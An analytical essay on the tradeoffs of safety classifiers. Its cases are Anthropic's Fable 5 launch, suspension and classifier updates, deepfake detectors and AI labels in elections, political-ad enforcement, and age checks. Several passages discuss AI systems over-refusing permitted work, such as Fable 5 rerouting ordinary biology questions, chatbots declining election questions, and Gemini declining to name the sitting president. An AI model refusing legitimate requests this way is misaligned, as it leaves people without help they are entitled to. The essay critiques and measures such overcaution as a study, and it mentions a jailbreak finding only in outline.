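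An agreed severity scale for jailbreaks would help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. A company and its regulator could agree before a launch what score would justify a suspension.

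The suspension stopped whatever misuse was getting through, but it also cut off users who had never asked about hacking. On June 14, security leaders sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the controls. More than 150 people have signed it, according to SANS, a security training organization. The signers thought Fable 5's safeguards were already overprotective and that the suspension had "taken the best models away from defenders". Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* also warned that the restriction could backfire.

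### July 1: a stricter cyber classifier

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but did not give its size.

The 99% figure applies only to a technique the developers already knew about when they trained the classifier. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the case for the suspension looks even weaker.

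By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier prevents very little harm. If the technique exposed only routine work that other models do just as well, blocking it has almost no benefit, and any increase in false alarms makes the new classifier worse than keeping the old one. Anthropic did gain permission to sell the model again, which may well have been worth it, since the alternative was no Fable 5 at all. But the extra blocks that programmers ran into served mainly to settle a dispute between the company and the government.

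### August 7: a narrower biology block

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for which biology requests the classifier should block. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. On August 7, Anthropic reported that the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users could now more easily get help with lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and healthcare professionals could get more support with clinical questions. Fable 5 still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

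The 85% figure measures the reduction in how much the classifier blocks, not the improvement in its accuracy. Suppose the old classifier rerouted 100 requests, of which 90 were harmless and ten were dangerous. If the new one reroutes 15, including all ten dangerous requests, false positives have fallen from 90 to five. If it reroutes 15 but only six of the dangerous ones, Anthropic could report the same 85% even though four dangerous requests now get through.

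Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. It gave no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier, so readers can't tell which of the two cases is closer to the truth. The announcements of June 9, June 30 and August 7 also omit the share of individual requests that the classifiers flag, the false-positive rate for biologists or security staff, and any estimate of how many harmful requests get through in normal use.

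Some of these gaps have good reasons. Misses in real traffic take a lot of work to count, and an exact miss rate on a subject might help attackers decide where to focus. Neither reason applies to false positives. Anthropic could publish the share of requests it flags, by subject and session length, without telling attackers much they couldn't learn by trying.

The August announcement applied the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announces the next version, instead applies it to how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions might be true, but the later one is a narrower achievement.

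### Was it right to launch so early?

Anthropic's case for the broad block is that the alternative was to hold the model back until the safeguards were better, which would have delayed it by "weeks or months". The history supports that estimate. The narrower biology classifier came 59 days after the launch. If Anthropic had waited for it, nobody would have had Fable 5 in the meantime. With 5% of use rerouted for 59 days, users lost about as much as they would have lost from a three-day delay for everybody. (The suspension took away nearly three more weeks, but it was not part of Anthropic's plan.)

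*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly argues that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is persuasive for people who used Anthropic's apps, since a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the model that would have answered it the week before. Developers on the API could be worse off, because a request that Opus would have answered might now be refused, but they could avoid this by turning on rerouting or staying with Opus.

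The three-day comparison assumes that every request is equally valuable, which favors Anthropic. The company believes that AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, and that is the work from which it withheld the new model. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 wouldn't help people who work on AI for cancer. But a delay would not have helped these researchers either, because they would have had to wait for the same classifier, possibly for longer, since Anthropic would have had less real traffic to learn from.

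Defenders have a stronger complaint, because their position depends on what attackers can do. If criminals get past the safeguards, or get similar abilities from another model, a security team that the classifiers keep blocking falls behind even though its own tools are no worse than before. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted defenders from the first day, but most security staff were not in that group.

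The benefits of launching early also have to outweigh whatever harm got past the safeguards. The company's cyber tests give some reason to think this harm was small. The announcements give no comparable figure for biology, where the possible harm is greatest. Blocking nearly the whole subject probably stopped more harmful requests than a precise classifier would have, which makes the June launch easier to defend on this point than the August update.

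Anthropic could have disrupted researchers' work less by having an access programme ready at launch. Checking who someone is does not require a classifier that can distinguish vaccine research from weapons research. On June 9, the company expected to admit some biomedical researchers "in the coming weeks". When it announced Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, developed with the US government, and expected to open enrolment to others soon. Vetting people takes time too, and admitting someone with a false identity could be very dangerous, but a company that plans to block a whole profession at launch can start vetting its members months earlier.

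Anthropic also relaxed the cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1 and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking than Fable 5, and its safeguards trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. A company that adopts a wide margin to meet a launch date may therefore keep it long after the launch, if each new model is more dangerous than the one for which it had improved its classifiers.

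## Detecting, labelling and refusing before an election

Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology block 59 days after launch, and biologists could then ask their questions again. But voters can't vote again in an election when a platform later improves its detector.

Fakes can also appear too late for anyone to examine them properly. *Deepfake decide eleição?* (Braun, 2026) describes a deepfake (a realistic AI imitation of a real person) that appeared a few days before Ireland's presidential election and showed the leading candidate withdrawing. In Germany, videos containing false claims about security threats appeared on the day of the parliamentary election.

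Platforms can't solve this by erring on the side of flagging, the approach Anthropic took with biology. A classifier that wrongly reroutes a biology question gives one user a weaker answer, but a platform that wrongly marks a real recording of a candidate as fake misinforms everyone who sees the mark and may let the candidate escape blame for something they really said.

### Deepfake detectors

Developers train a detector on real and AI-generated examples so that it learns the traces generators leave. The detector gives each new item a score, which many websites present as the probability that AI made it. The traces differ between generators and can disappear when somebody compresses, crops or re-records a file. In February 2024, staff of the human rights group WITNESS tested a detector on a fake phone call in which Joe Biden seemed to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.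 GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* reports that the tool rated a downloaded copy 74% likely to be fake, but rated a re-recording of the same call "highly likely real".

#### Real photographs flagged as fake

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five AI image detectors in April and May 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It used 15 real photographs related to the Iran war and made two AI-edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike.

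| Tool | Real photos flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Hive and Sightengine flagged no real photographs but missed more heavy edits than the other tools, which would be expected if their makers had set a high threshold. Thresholds don't explain all the differences, though, because AI or Not had lower rates of both kinds of error than ZeroGPT and ScamAI. All these figures are rough. Flagging none of fifteen real photographs is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 18%, so Hive and Sightengine may wrongly flag real photographs more often than these results suggest.

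ZeroGPT's chief executive pointed out that photographs from war zones often have the blur, high contrast and odd lighting that can mislead a detector. This is a fair defence of the software, but phone footage from a crowded evening rally often has the same problems.

ScamAI flagged 14 of the light edits and Hive flagged four. Neither result is clearly wrong, because the industry has not agreed how much AI editing makes a photograph "AI-generated", and better software can't settle that disagreement. If a campaign uses AI to brighten a candidate's portrait, opponents could run it through a strict detector and tell voters that the picture is fake.

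The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had a similar problem when he posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Hive rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background, and social media users cited the score as proof that he was dead. In the last days before the US midterms, fact-checkers ran the audio of a fabricated TV news clip through Hive and got a score of 99.1%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A voter could not tell from these two scores which clip was real.

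#### Tests on political material

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and suspected deepfakes shared on social media. It measured each detector's AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The best detector from academia or government reached 75% on images and 74% on videos. Four of the nine commercial image tools exceeded 94%, but the best of the three commercial video tools reached only 78%.

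Most people use a detector's verdict rather than its ranking, and the verdicts were worse. One freely available AI model labelled every item fake. Since most of the items were fake, it got 86% of the images and 82% of the videos right. None of the three commercial video tools matched it, and Hive got only 45% of the videos right. Hive's main problem in this test was probably that it missed about two-thirds of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues instead attribute its result to a tendency to label real videos fake, because its false acceptance rate was 66%. But the model that labelled everything fake had a false acceptance rate of 0%, so this rate must count fakes that passed as real. The database contains only a few dozen real items, so it can't show precisely how often the tools raise false alarms.

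OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than any of the commercial detectors, with an AUC of 97% on images and 85% on videos. The researchers suggest that paid chatbots may benefit from searching the web. If so, these scores probably overstate how well GPT-5 would detect a fake released on the eve of a vote, because fact-checkers had already written about many of the fakes in the test but would not yet have written about a new one.

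*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on false alarms. The researchers collected 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests, and ran published video detectors on them without retraining. Developers had set the thresholds to flag 5% of real videos in general, but the detectors flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of the political clips. The researchers' own detector, designed with this problem in mind, still flagged about 8%.

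If 1% of the political clips on a platform are fake and its detector flags 12% of the real ones, at least 92% of its flags will be wrong. A platform that labelled every flagged clip automatically would mislead voters far more often than it warned them correctly.

#### A score and a phone call

Fact-checkers in the midterms used detectors more carefully. The fabricated TV clip with the 99.1% score carried the branding of the station WABI and claimed that a politician, Troy Jackson, had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe. The fact-checking outlet Lead Stories also searched for matching news reports, found none, and asked WABI, whose general manager confirmed that the station had not produced or aired the video. In another fake, a man claimed to be a former student of the Senate nominee James Talarico. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the real person whose identity the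 video used said he was not the man in it.

Direct confirmation is much stronger evidence than a score and often takes a single phone call. It worked well in these cases because the fakes used the names of real people and organizations, as was common in this campaign. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes other videos that misused people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates.

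A fake video is harder to debunk when the person on screen doesn't exist, because no real speaker can deny having made it. A fact-checker has to examine the account that posted the video and may have to rely more on a detector. Before Brazil's election in October 2026, AI-generated "voters" on TikTok announced whom they would support for president. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the videos' total views at 7.4 million.

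### Real recordings and the liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a damaging real recording as fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Cakiroglu and colleagues give an example from 2025, when the US president said a video from the White House was AI-generated after his own staff had said it was real.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a true story misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults were shown reports of real scandals, followed by a response the researchers had invented for the politician. Politicians who falsely claimed that the story was misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised. The claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. However, the researchers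 ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so voters may now be readier to doubt what they see. A detector that wrongly flags real footage as AI-generated could make the false claim more persuasive.

#### A retraction in Oregon

A real video can be wrongly called fake even when no politician is being dishonest. On October 10, 2026, Nafisa Fai, a candidate for county chair in Oregon, spoke at an event in Minneapolis. Five days later, a clip showing her in front of an upside-down American flag went viral. The Oregon Journalism Project, a news outlet, interviewed her, and a supporter of her campaign then supplied a different video in which the flag was the right way up. On October 19, the outlet published a story calling the viral clip a deepfake.

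Readers asked why the images conflicted. The outlet obtained new images and withdrew the story the next day, as Oregon Journalism Project's *Editor's Note, October 20* explains. By then others had repeated the claim. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) covers the reaction in the candidate's party. In *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’*, an opinion piece critical of the press, Slager (2026) says that Axios also published and then withdrew the claim, and that footage broadcast from the event showed the flag upside down.

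The journalists got human confirmation, but from the candidate's side, which had an obvious interest in the answer. A call to whoever filmed the event would have been a better check. The outlet also had two weeks before the vote to correct its mistake. If the clip had gone viral on the last weekend, many people would have voted before they saw a retraction.

Asking only whether AI was involved can also confuse people. In August 2026, a campaign video showed Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, with five fingers on his left hand, although he lost one in a factory accident decades ago. Projeto Comprova's *Vídeo de Lula com dez dedos gera discussão sobre uso de IA* (2026) reports that some viewers suspected AI manipulation, and the video fed a conspiracy theory that a double had replaced him. A high detector score could mean that AI had invented the whole speech or that an editor had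 used it to retouch one hand, so the score wouldn't show whether Lula said those words, which is what voters mainly need to know.

### AI labels on platforms

A platform can read a file's metadata, which may record the software that made or edited it, rather than guess whether AI was used. In May 2024, Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard signals of this kind or when users disclosed that they had used AI.

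The signals were often accurate, but the label was misleading. Editing programs added the signals even when a photographer had used an AI tool only for a minor correction, so the label appeared on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on one of his pictures of a basketball game. In July 2024, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September, it moved the label on AI-edited content into a menu but kept it visible on AI-generated content.

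The new wording was an improvement because it no longer described a photograph as made by AI when AI had only retouched it. Moving the label was more doubtful. It protects photographers who remove a speck of dust, but it also hides the notice when an edit changes an image's meaning, such as when somebody adds a burning ballot box to a real street scene. Metadata alone may not distinguish the two kinds of edit.

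This method also misses a lot, because a screenshot usually doesn't keep the original file's metadata and some platforms remove it on upload. Anyone who wants to deceive voters can easily remove it too. Many labels therefore depend on creators' honesty. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS, in *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*, that responsible campaigns label their AI content but "the bad and nefarious actors just aren't".

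Brazil's electoral rules ban deepfakes and require a notice on AI content, but many posts in the 2026 campaign broke these rules. The fact-checking organization Lupa examined 920 posts that used AI and classed 554 as deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Only 371 of the 920, about 40%, carried a notice that AI had produced or altered them, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reports that many of the deepfakes presented false endorsements of candidates, and that some got millions of views. Lupa looked for AI content, so its figures don't show what share of all political posts were fake.

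#### What people infer from a missing label

When only some false items carry a label, people may take the absence of a label as a sign that an item is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named this *The Implied Truth Effect* in a 2020 paper. In their first experiment, 5,271 people judged the accuracy of true and false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines believed those headlines less than a control group did, but believed the false headlines without warnings slightly more.

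The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a label |
|---|---:|---:|
| No labels at all | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "true" labels on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Warning labels roughly halved people's willingness to share the labelled headlines, but raised their willingness to share unlabelled ones by 6.4 percentage points. If these effects stayed the same however many headlines had warnings, fact-checkers would have to label at least 32% of false headlines to reduce sharing overall. The true figure is probably lower, because people should infer less from a missing label when labels are rare. Marking some true headlines as true removed the increase in sharing for unlabelled headlines,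 since readers could then see that nobody had checked them.

Unlike these warnings that a headline was false, an AI label indicates only that AI produced it. In experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate even if they were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. AI labels can therefore make honest posts less credible, as well as making unlabelled posts more credible. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a user study with more than 1,300 participants in the US and Europe, found that people relied too heavily on AI labels in both these ways.

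In Lupa's sample, 60% of AI posts were unlabelled, so a Brazilian voter who took a missing label to mean "real" would often have been wrong. A platform can reduce this risk by stating beside the label that many AI posts are unlabelled. Results from the third group in the sharing experiment suggest that the platform could also mark recordings whose origin it has confirmed, though confirming them takes more work.

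### Classifiers for political ads

Platforms have long required political advertisers to prove who they are and disclose who paid for an ad. Some advertisers don't declare their ads as political, so Facebook used an automated classifier and human reviewers to find the undeclared ones. Facebook checked ads before they ran and sometimes took them down later.

For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads between July 2020 and February 2021, a period that included the US presidential election. They examined undeclared ads that had passed the first check and begun to run.

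| | Facebook flagged it as political | Facebook did not flag it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | unknown |

Facebook caught 22% of these ads, with a precision of 45%, so it made more wrong decisions than right ones. The whole system almost certainly caught a larger share, because the audit could not include ads that the first check stopped. Facebook said it had rejected, between March and election day, 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US because the advertisers had not completed the authorization process.

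The precision figure may be too generous. It comes from a sample of 300 ads that Facebook had flagged in the US. Three of the researchers judged 166 of these not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. The estimate of 45% counts all the disputed ads as correct flags. Excluding them lowers it to 28%. But the disputes also show that Facebook had a hard task, since even three experts with its written policy couldn't agree on nearly a quarter of the ads.

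Facebook also misclassified ads that clearly had nothing to do with politics. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas inviting people to look at new models. Ads for products and services made up 24% of the sample. Others concerned Covid or health, which Facebook's policy made hard to separate from politics. Facebook responded by exempting government health bodies, according to GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster. A community group advertising a weekend vaccine drive could still have its ad taken down.

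In an earlier experiment, which the audit also cites, researchers submitted 238 ads that were not political. Facebook wrongly prohibited ten of them (4.2%), and Google prohibited none. Because most ads are not political, even a low error rate like Facebook's can produce enough false positives to make precision low.

#### Slow detection and uneven misses

Facebook took down half of the ads it detected within about two days, but two days is the whole of the last weekend before a Tuesday vote. Users saw the detected ads more than two billion times before Facebook acted. Facebook detected about 55,000 of the ads only after they had run for more than a week or had already stopped. Detection that late helps researchers study the campaign afterwards but does little for voters.

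The misses were also much more common outside the United States. Among clearly political advertisers, Facebook failed to detect 0.85% of ads in the US and up to 45% in some other countries. A classifier's performance in one country is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another country's election. Even in the US, some advertisers kept running undeclared political ads during Facebook's temporary ban on political ads after the election.

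#### Leaving the EU market

New EU transparency rules for political advertising applied from October 10, 2025. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply, and Meta called the requirements "unworkable". Meta's ban also covered ads on social issues.

A platform that leaves the market still needs a classifier to recognise political ads and reject them. Leaving also makes some of the classifier's errors more harmful. Under the old system, a charity whose ad Facebook wrongly flagged could complete the authorization process, declare the ad and run it again. Under a ban it can only appeal, and the appeal may not be decided before the vote. An advertiser who hides an ad's political purpose also gains more than before, because honest competitors have gone. A ban makes sense if a company can't meet the legal duties, but how well it works depends on the classifier.

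### Chatbots that decline election questions

Developers can protect voters from wrong answers by making a chatbot decline election questions. They use a classifier or written instructions to recognise these questions, and the chatbot replies with a stock message, often with a link to an official site. Google did this with Gemini in 2024 and told users to try Google Search. OpenAI took a narrower approach. ChatGPT sent Americans who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, about a million times in the month before the 2024 election. In the same month it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the main candidates.

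OpenAI's numbers show that people used these features a lot, but they don't measure how much harm the features prevented. A request for a cartoon of Donald Trump on a horse counts toward the 250,000 refusals just as much as a request for a fake photograph of his arrest.

Caution about voting facts was reasonable. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a group of journalists and researchers, put 26 voting questions to five leading models and asked election officials and other experts to grade the answers. The experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. No model correctly answered that Texas law forbids voters to wear a campaign hat at the polls. The group used the models through APIs rather than the public apps, so app users may have seen more of the safeguards. The models tested are long out of date, and chatbots now routinely search the web.

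Refusals cause errors too. AI Forensics, a European research group, found in 2024 that Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer election questions much more often in English than in German, so the same policy gave German voters less protection. In March 2025, months after the US election, TechCrunch reported that Gemini had declined to name the sitting US president and vice-president. A company's election rule can easily outlast the election if nobody has set an end date.

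Whether a chatbot should refuse depends on the question. If a million people ask where to vote and the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, it sends 20,000 voters to the wrong place. A link to the official lookup page adds only one click, so a refusal with a working link is usually better than an answer from memory for these questions. Refusing is much less useful when somebody asks how two candidates differ on taxes, because no official page compares them and the person may turn to a worse source.

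Developers can test this quickly by sending the chatbot a fixed list of questions in every language and state it serves, then counting wrong answers, needless refusals and broken links. Asking 26 questions in each of 50 states produces 1,300 answers, which a script can collect in an hour, though experts will need much longer to grade them. A company still adding measures two weeks before the vote, as OpenAI was in 2026, has enough time to run this test but little time to fix a fault and retest.

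### The last days before the vote

A link to official voting information is the safest of these tools to run automatically up to the last minute, because showing it doesn't accuse anyone and showing it by mistake wastes only a few seconds. Somebody should still check the link daily, since polling places can change.

A platform can also keep automatic AI labels running if they say how an item was made and are based on reliable signals. Some AI companies offer a classifier that recognises only their own tool's output. A positive result can be useful evidence, but a negative one shows only that the classifier found no sign of that tool. Ideally, the platform would not introduce a new label in the final week, when it has no time to learn how people misread it.

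General deepfake detectors need human confirmation before anyone publishes a verdict, because they make too many mistakes on real political footage. They are still useful for deciding what to check first. A fact-checking team that can investigate 40 clips a day can start with those that have both a high score and a large audience. A low score should not clear a clip that is spreading quickly, because the tools miss many fake videos.

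Whoever confirms a clip should have direct knowledge and, if possible, no stake in the result. For a fake news report, this would be the station. For a supposed security threat, it would be the police or the election office. When only a campaign can answer, journalists should ask for the full original recording and look for a second source. Fact-checkers can collect these contacts months earlier and share the work. Lead Stories, for example, joined the Associated Press and five other newsrooms to track midterm misinformation. Campaigns can also prepare by setting up a channel for quickly sending voters authentic recordings. However, more than a dozen members of Congress told NOTUS in 2025 that they had no emergency plan for deepfakes.

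If nobody can confirm whether a clip is real before the polls open, a platform can label the clip's origin as unverified and stop recommending it while people keep checking. If the clip is real, this does some harm, but less than falsely calling it fake, and the platform can reverse both steps within minutes.

Platforms can prepare more for political ads because they decide when to accept them. Facebook paused new political ads seven days before the 2020 US election, partly to review existing ones again. An early cutoff gives reviewers time to correct wrong approvals and wrong rejections, but it also stops a candidate from answering a late attack with a new ad. A platform could keep a small human team working through the last weekend to approve such replies and hear appeals from advertisers the classifier wrongly blocked.

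## Introducing age checks and removal rules by a legal date

A platform can decide how much to rely on a deepfake detector and can switch it off after the vote. It has less choice when a law requires a safety tool, because the tool has to be running on the date the law sets, and a regulator can fine the company if too much harm gets through afterwards.

Since July 25, 2025, the UK has required websites to check users' ages before showing pornography and some other harmful content. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Since May 19, 2026, the US has given platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent.

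### Estimating age from a face

A website can check someone's age with an identity document, a bank record or a picture of their face. The last method, facial age estimation, usually takes less than a minute and doesn't require an ID. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on faces of known age analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure. The system compares the estimated age with a threshold and typically tells the website only whether the user passed. Most providers then delete the picture. (OpenAI's age predictor, by contrast, works from how people use their accounts.)

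The estimate is rough because people of the same age can look years apart, especially during puberty. If a model is typically wrong by two or three years, it will rarely mistake a 25-year-old for a 15-year-old, but it will often mistake a 15-year-old for a 16-year-old. Most errors therefore involve people within a few years of the age limit.

Australia's government paid for a trial of age-check systems before its law took effect. Part D of the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) gives six providers' error rates by user age, with the age limit set at 16. Here, a false negative is a child whom the check lets in, and a false positive is an older user whom it blocks. The trial uses the two terms the other way round.

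| True age | Tests | Wrongly let in | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% | – |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 374 | 73% | – |
| 16 | 770 | – | 14% |
| 17 | 901 | – | 9% |
| 18 | 1,987 | – | 2% |
| 19 | 2,084 | – | 6% |
| 20 | 1,174 | – | 4% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | – | 1% |

The systems must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, because 73% of the 15-year-olds passed, and fewer than half would have if the estimates were evenly scattered around people's true ages. If the errors follow a bell curve with the spread that the trial reports, the overestimate averaged about two years. This explains both why so many children got in and why the systems blocked so few 16-year-olds.

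Errors also occur further below the limit than the organisers suggest. They wrote that a limit of 13 "reliably rejected" 11- and 12-year-olds, but their results show that 47% of the 11-year-olds and 63% of the 12-year-olds got through. The table above also leaves out two providers that performed consistently badly. Its figures are therefore a fair guide to the better products, which a careful buyer could choose, but they make the industry look more accurate than it is.

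#### What a buffer does

A website can let in fewer children by accepting only people who look clearly older than the limit. The gap between the limit and the age at which it accepts people is called a buffer. In the trial's example, a website with a limit of 18 accepts anyone who looks 21 or over, rejects anyone who looks under 15, and asks everyone in between for another form of proof.

Suppose a system's age estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The table shows the share of people who pass an age limit of 16, with and without a three-year buffer.

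| Exact age | Pass if they look 16 | Pass if they look 19 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 21% | 2% |
| 15 | 34% | 5% |
| 17 | 66% | 21% |
| 18 | 79% | 34% |
| 20 | 95% | 66% |
| 22 | 99% | 88% |

The buffer lets in 5% of 15-year-olds instead of 34%, but it also stops 79% of 17-year-olds and about a third of 20-year-olds. If a system overestimates teenagers' ages by two years, as the systems in the trial seem to have done, the website needs a buffer two years larger for the same protection.

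The harm from a wrongful block depends on whether the person has another quick way to prove their age. A 20-year-old with a driving licence loses a minute or two, but a 16-year-old without a passport or licence may have none. The organisers acknowledged that a buffer makes wrongful blocks inevitable and that websites need another method to correct them. They also found that few providers gave clear guidance on how wide the buffer should be, so some websites had to guess.

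#### The critics' re-analysis

Critics who want the trial report withdrawn re-analysed its data and found that 23,040 of the 28,514 age-estimation tests used a batch of images of unclear origin. If the images came from a public collection, providers may already have trained their systems on them. Only 4,728 tests took place in schools, and only 746 used mystery shoppers. The evidence on adults is particularly weak because just 833 of the real-world tests involved people aged 17 or over.

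The critics also found that, in the school tests with an age limit of 16, Yoti's system let in 30% of 13-year-olds and 56% of 15-year-olds. Unissey's let in 34% of 12-year-olds and 84% of 15-year-olds, and Privately's let in 43% of 10-year-olds and 87% of 15-year-olds. Some of the age groups in these tests were very small (one provider had only four test subjects under 13), so the exact percentages may not mean much.

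A platform will probably buy one system, so these separate results are more useful to it than an average. The critics concluded that none of the systems was good enough, but they largely judged each one as the only check. The organisers recommend following an uncertain estimate with a stronger check, so the critics' conclusion is too strong as a verdict on age checks in general. But a system that mistakes two in five 10-year-olds for 16-year-olds would need such a wide buffer that most teenagers who are old enough would have to prove their age another way.

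### The UK restricts war reports and a Goya

The UK's Online Safety Act requires sites to protect under-18s from pornography and from content that encourages self-harm, eating disorders or violence. A social media platform needs one tool to classify which posts are for adults only and another to check who is an adult. If the first tool wrongly restricts a post, teenagers and adults who have not taken the age check cannot see it, even if the age check is perfect.

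The first tool produced some strange results. The BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks*, published within about a week of the deadline, describes posts that X restricted for users who had not verified their age. One was a video of a man in Gaza looking for his family's bodies in the rubble, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. Others were a clip of a drone exploding in mid-air over Ukraine, a picture of Goya's painting *Saturn Devouring His Son*, and a speech in Parliament about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. Reddit restricted a 48,000-member forum on the war in Ukraine and some groups about healthcare.

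Adults who browse without logging in could not avoid this. A platform usually stores the result of an age check in the user's account, so it can't tell whether a logged-out visitor has passed one, and the company's safest course is to treat all logged-out visitors as children. Up to 37% of X's UK users and 59% of Reddit's use the sites while logged out. For the adults among them, the false-positive rate on restricted posts is close to 100%, however accurate the age check is.

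The restrictions also protected children. The BBC found that X significantly restricted violent and pornographic content for accounts without age verification. But it could not establish how many public-interest posts the platforms had restricted, so nobody can calculate the precision of X's restrictions from the BBC's examples.

#### Why fines lead to overblocking

Suppose a platform thinks there is a chance q that a post is harmful. With B as the harm prevented by blocking a harmful post and C as the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking does more good than harm if

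q × B > (1 − q) × C, so q > C / (B + C)

The company has different incentives. It compares F, the fine it expects for leaving up a harmful post, with L, the money it loses by blocking a harmless one. It will therefore block a post if q, the probability that the post is harmful, is greater than L / (F + L).

Suppose missing a harmful post is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The platform should then block posts with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. But if missing a harmful post costs the platform 99 times as much money as blocking a harmless one, it makes more money by blocking everything above 1%. Take 1,000 posts that each have a 5% chance of being harmful. Blocking them all stops about 50 harmful posts and 950 harmless ones. If blocking a harmless post does one unit of harm, this prevents about 450 units of harm and causes about 950, but the platform still makes more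 money by doing it.

The maximum UK fine is £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases a court can order a service blocked in the country. Regulators punish inadequate systems rather than single posts, so F is tiny for any one decision. But a company that sets one threshold for millions of posts faces the same tradeoff, and it loses almost nothing if a war video gets slightly fewer views.

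Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, has warned that it can also fine companies for breaching users' freedom of speech under the act. This should discourage companies from removing too much, but probably less than other fines discourage them from removing too little, because a parent can show the regulator what their child saw, while an adult whose feed leaves out a news report may never know it existed. The penalties Ofcom has imposed include a £1 million fine on AVS, a company that runs pornography sites. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* discusses this fine alongside Ofcom's demand that age checks be highly effective.

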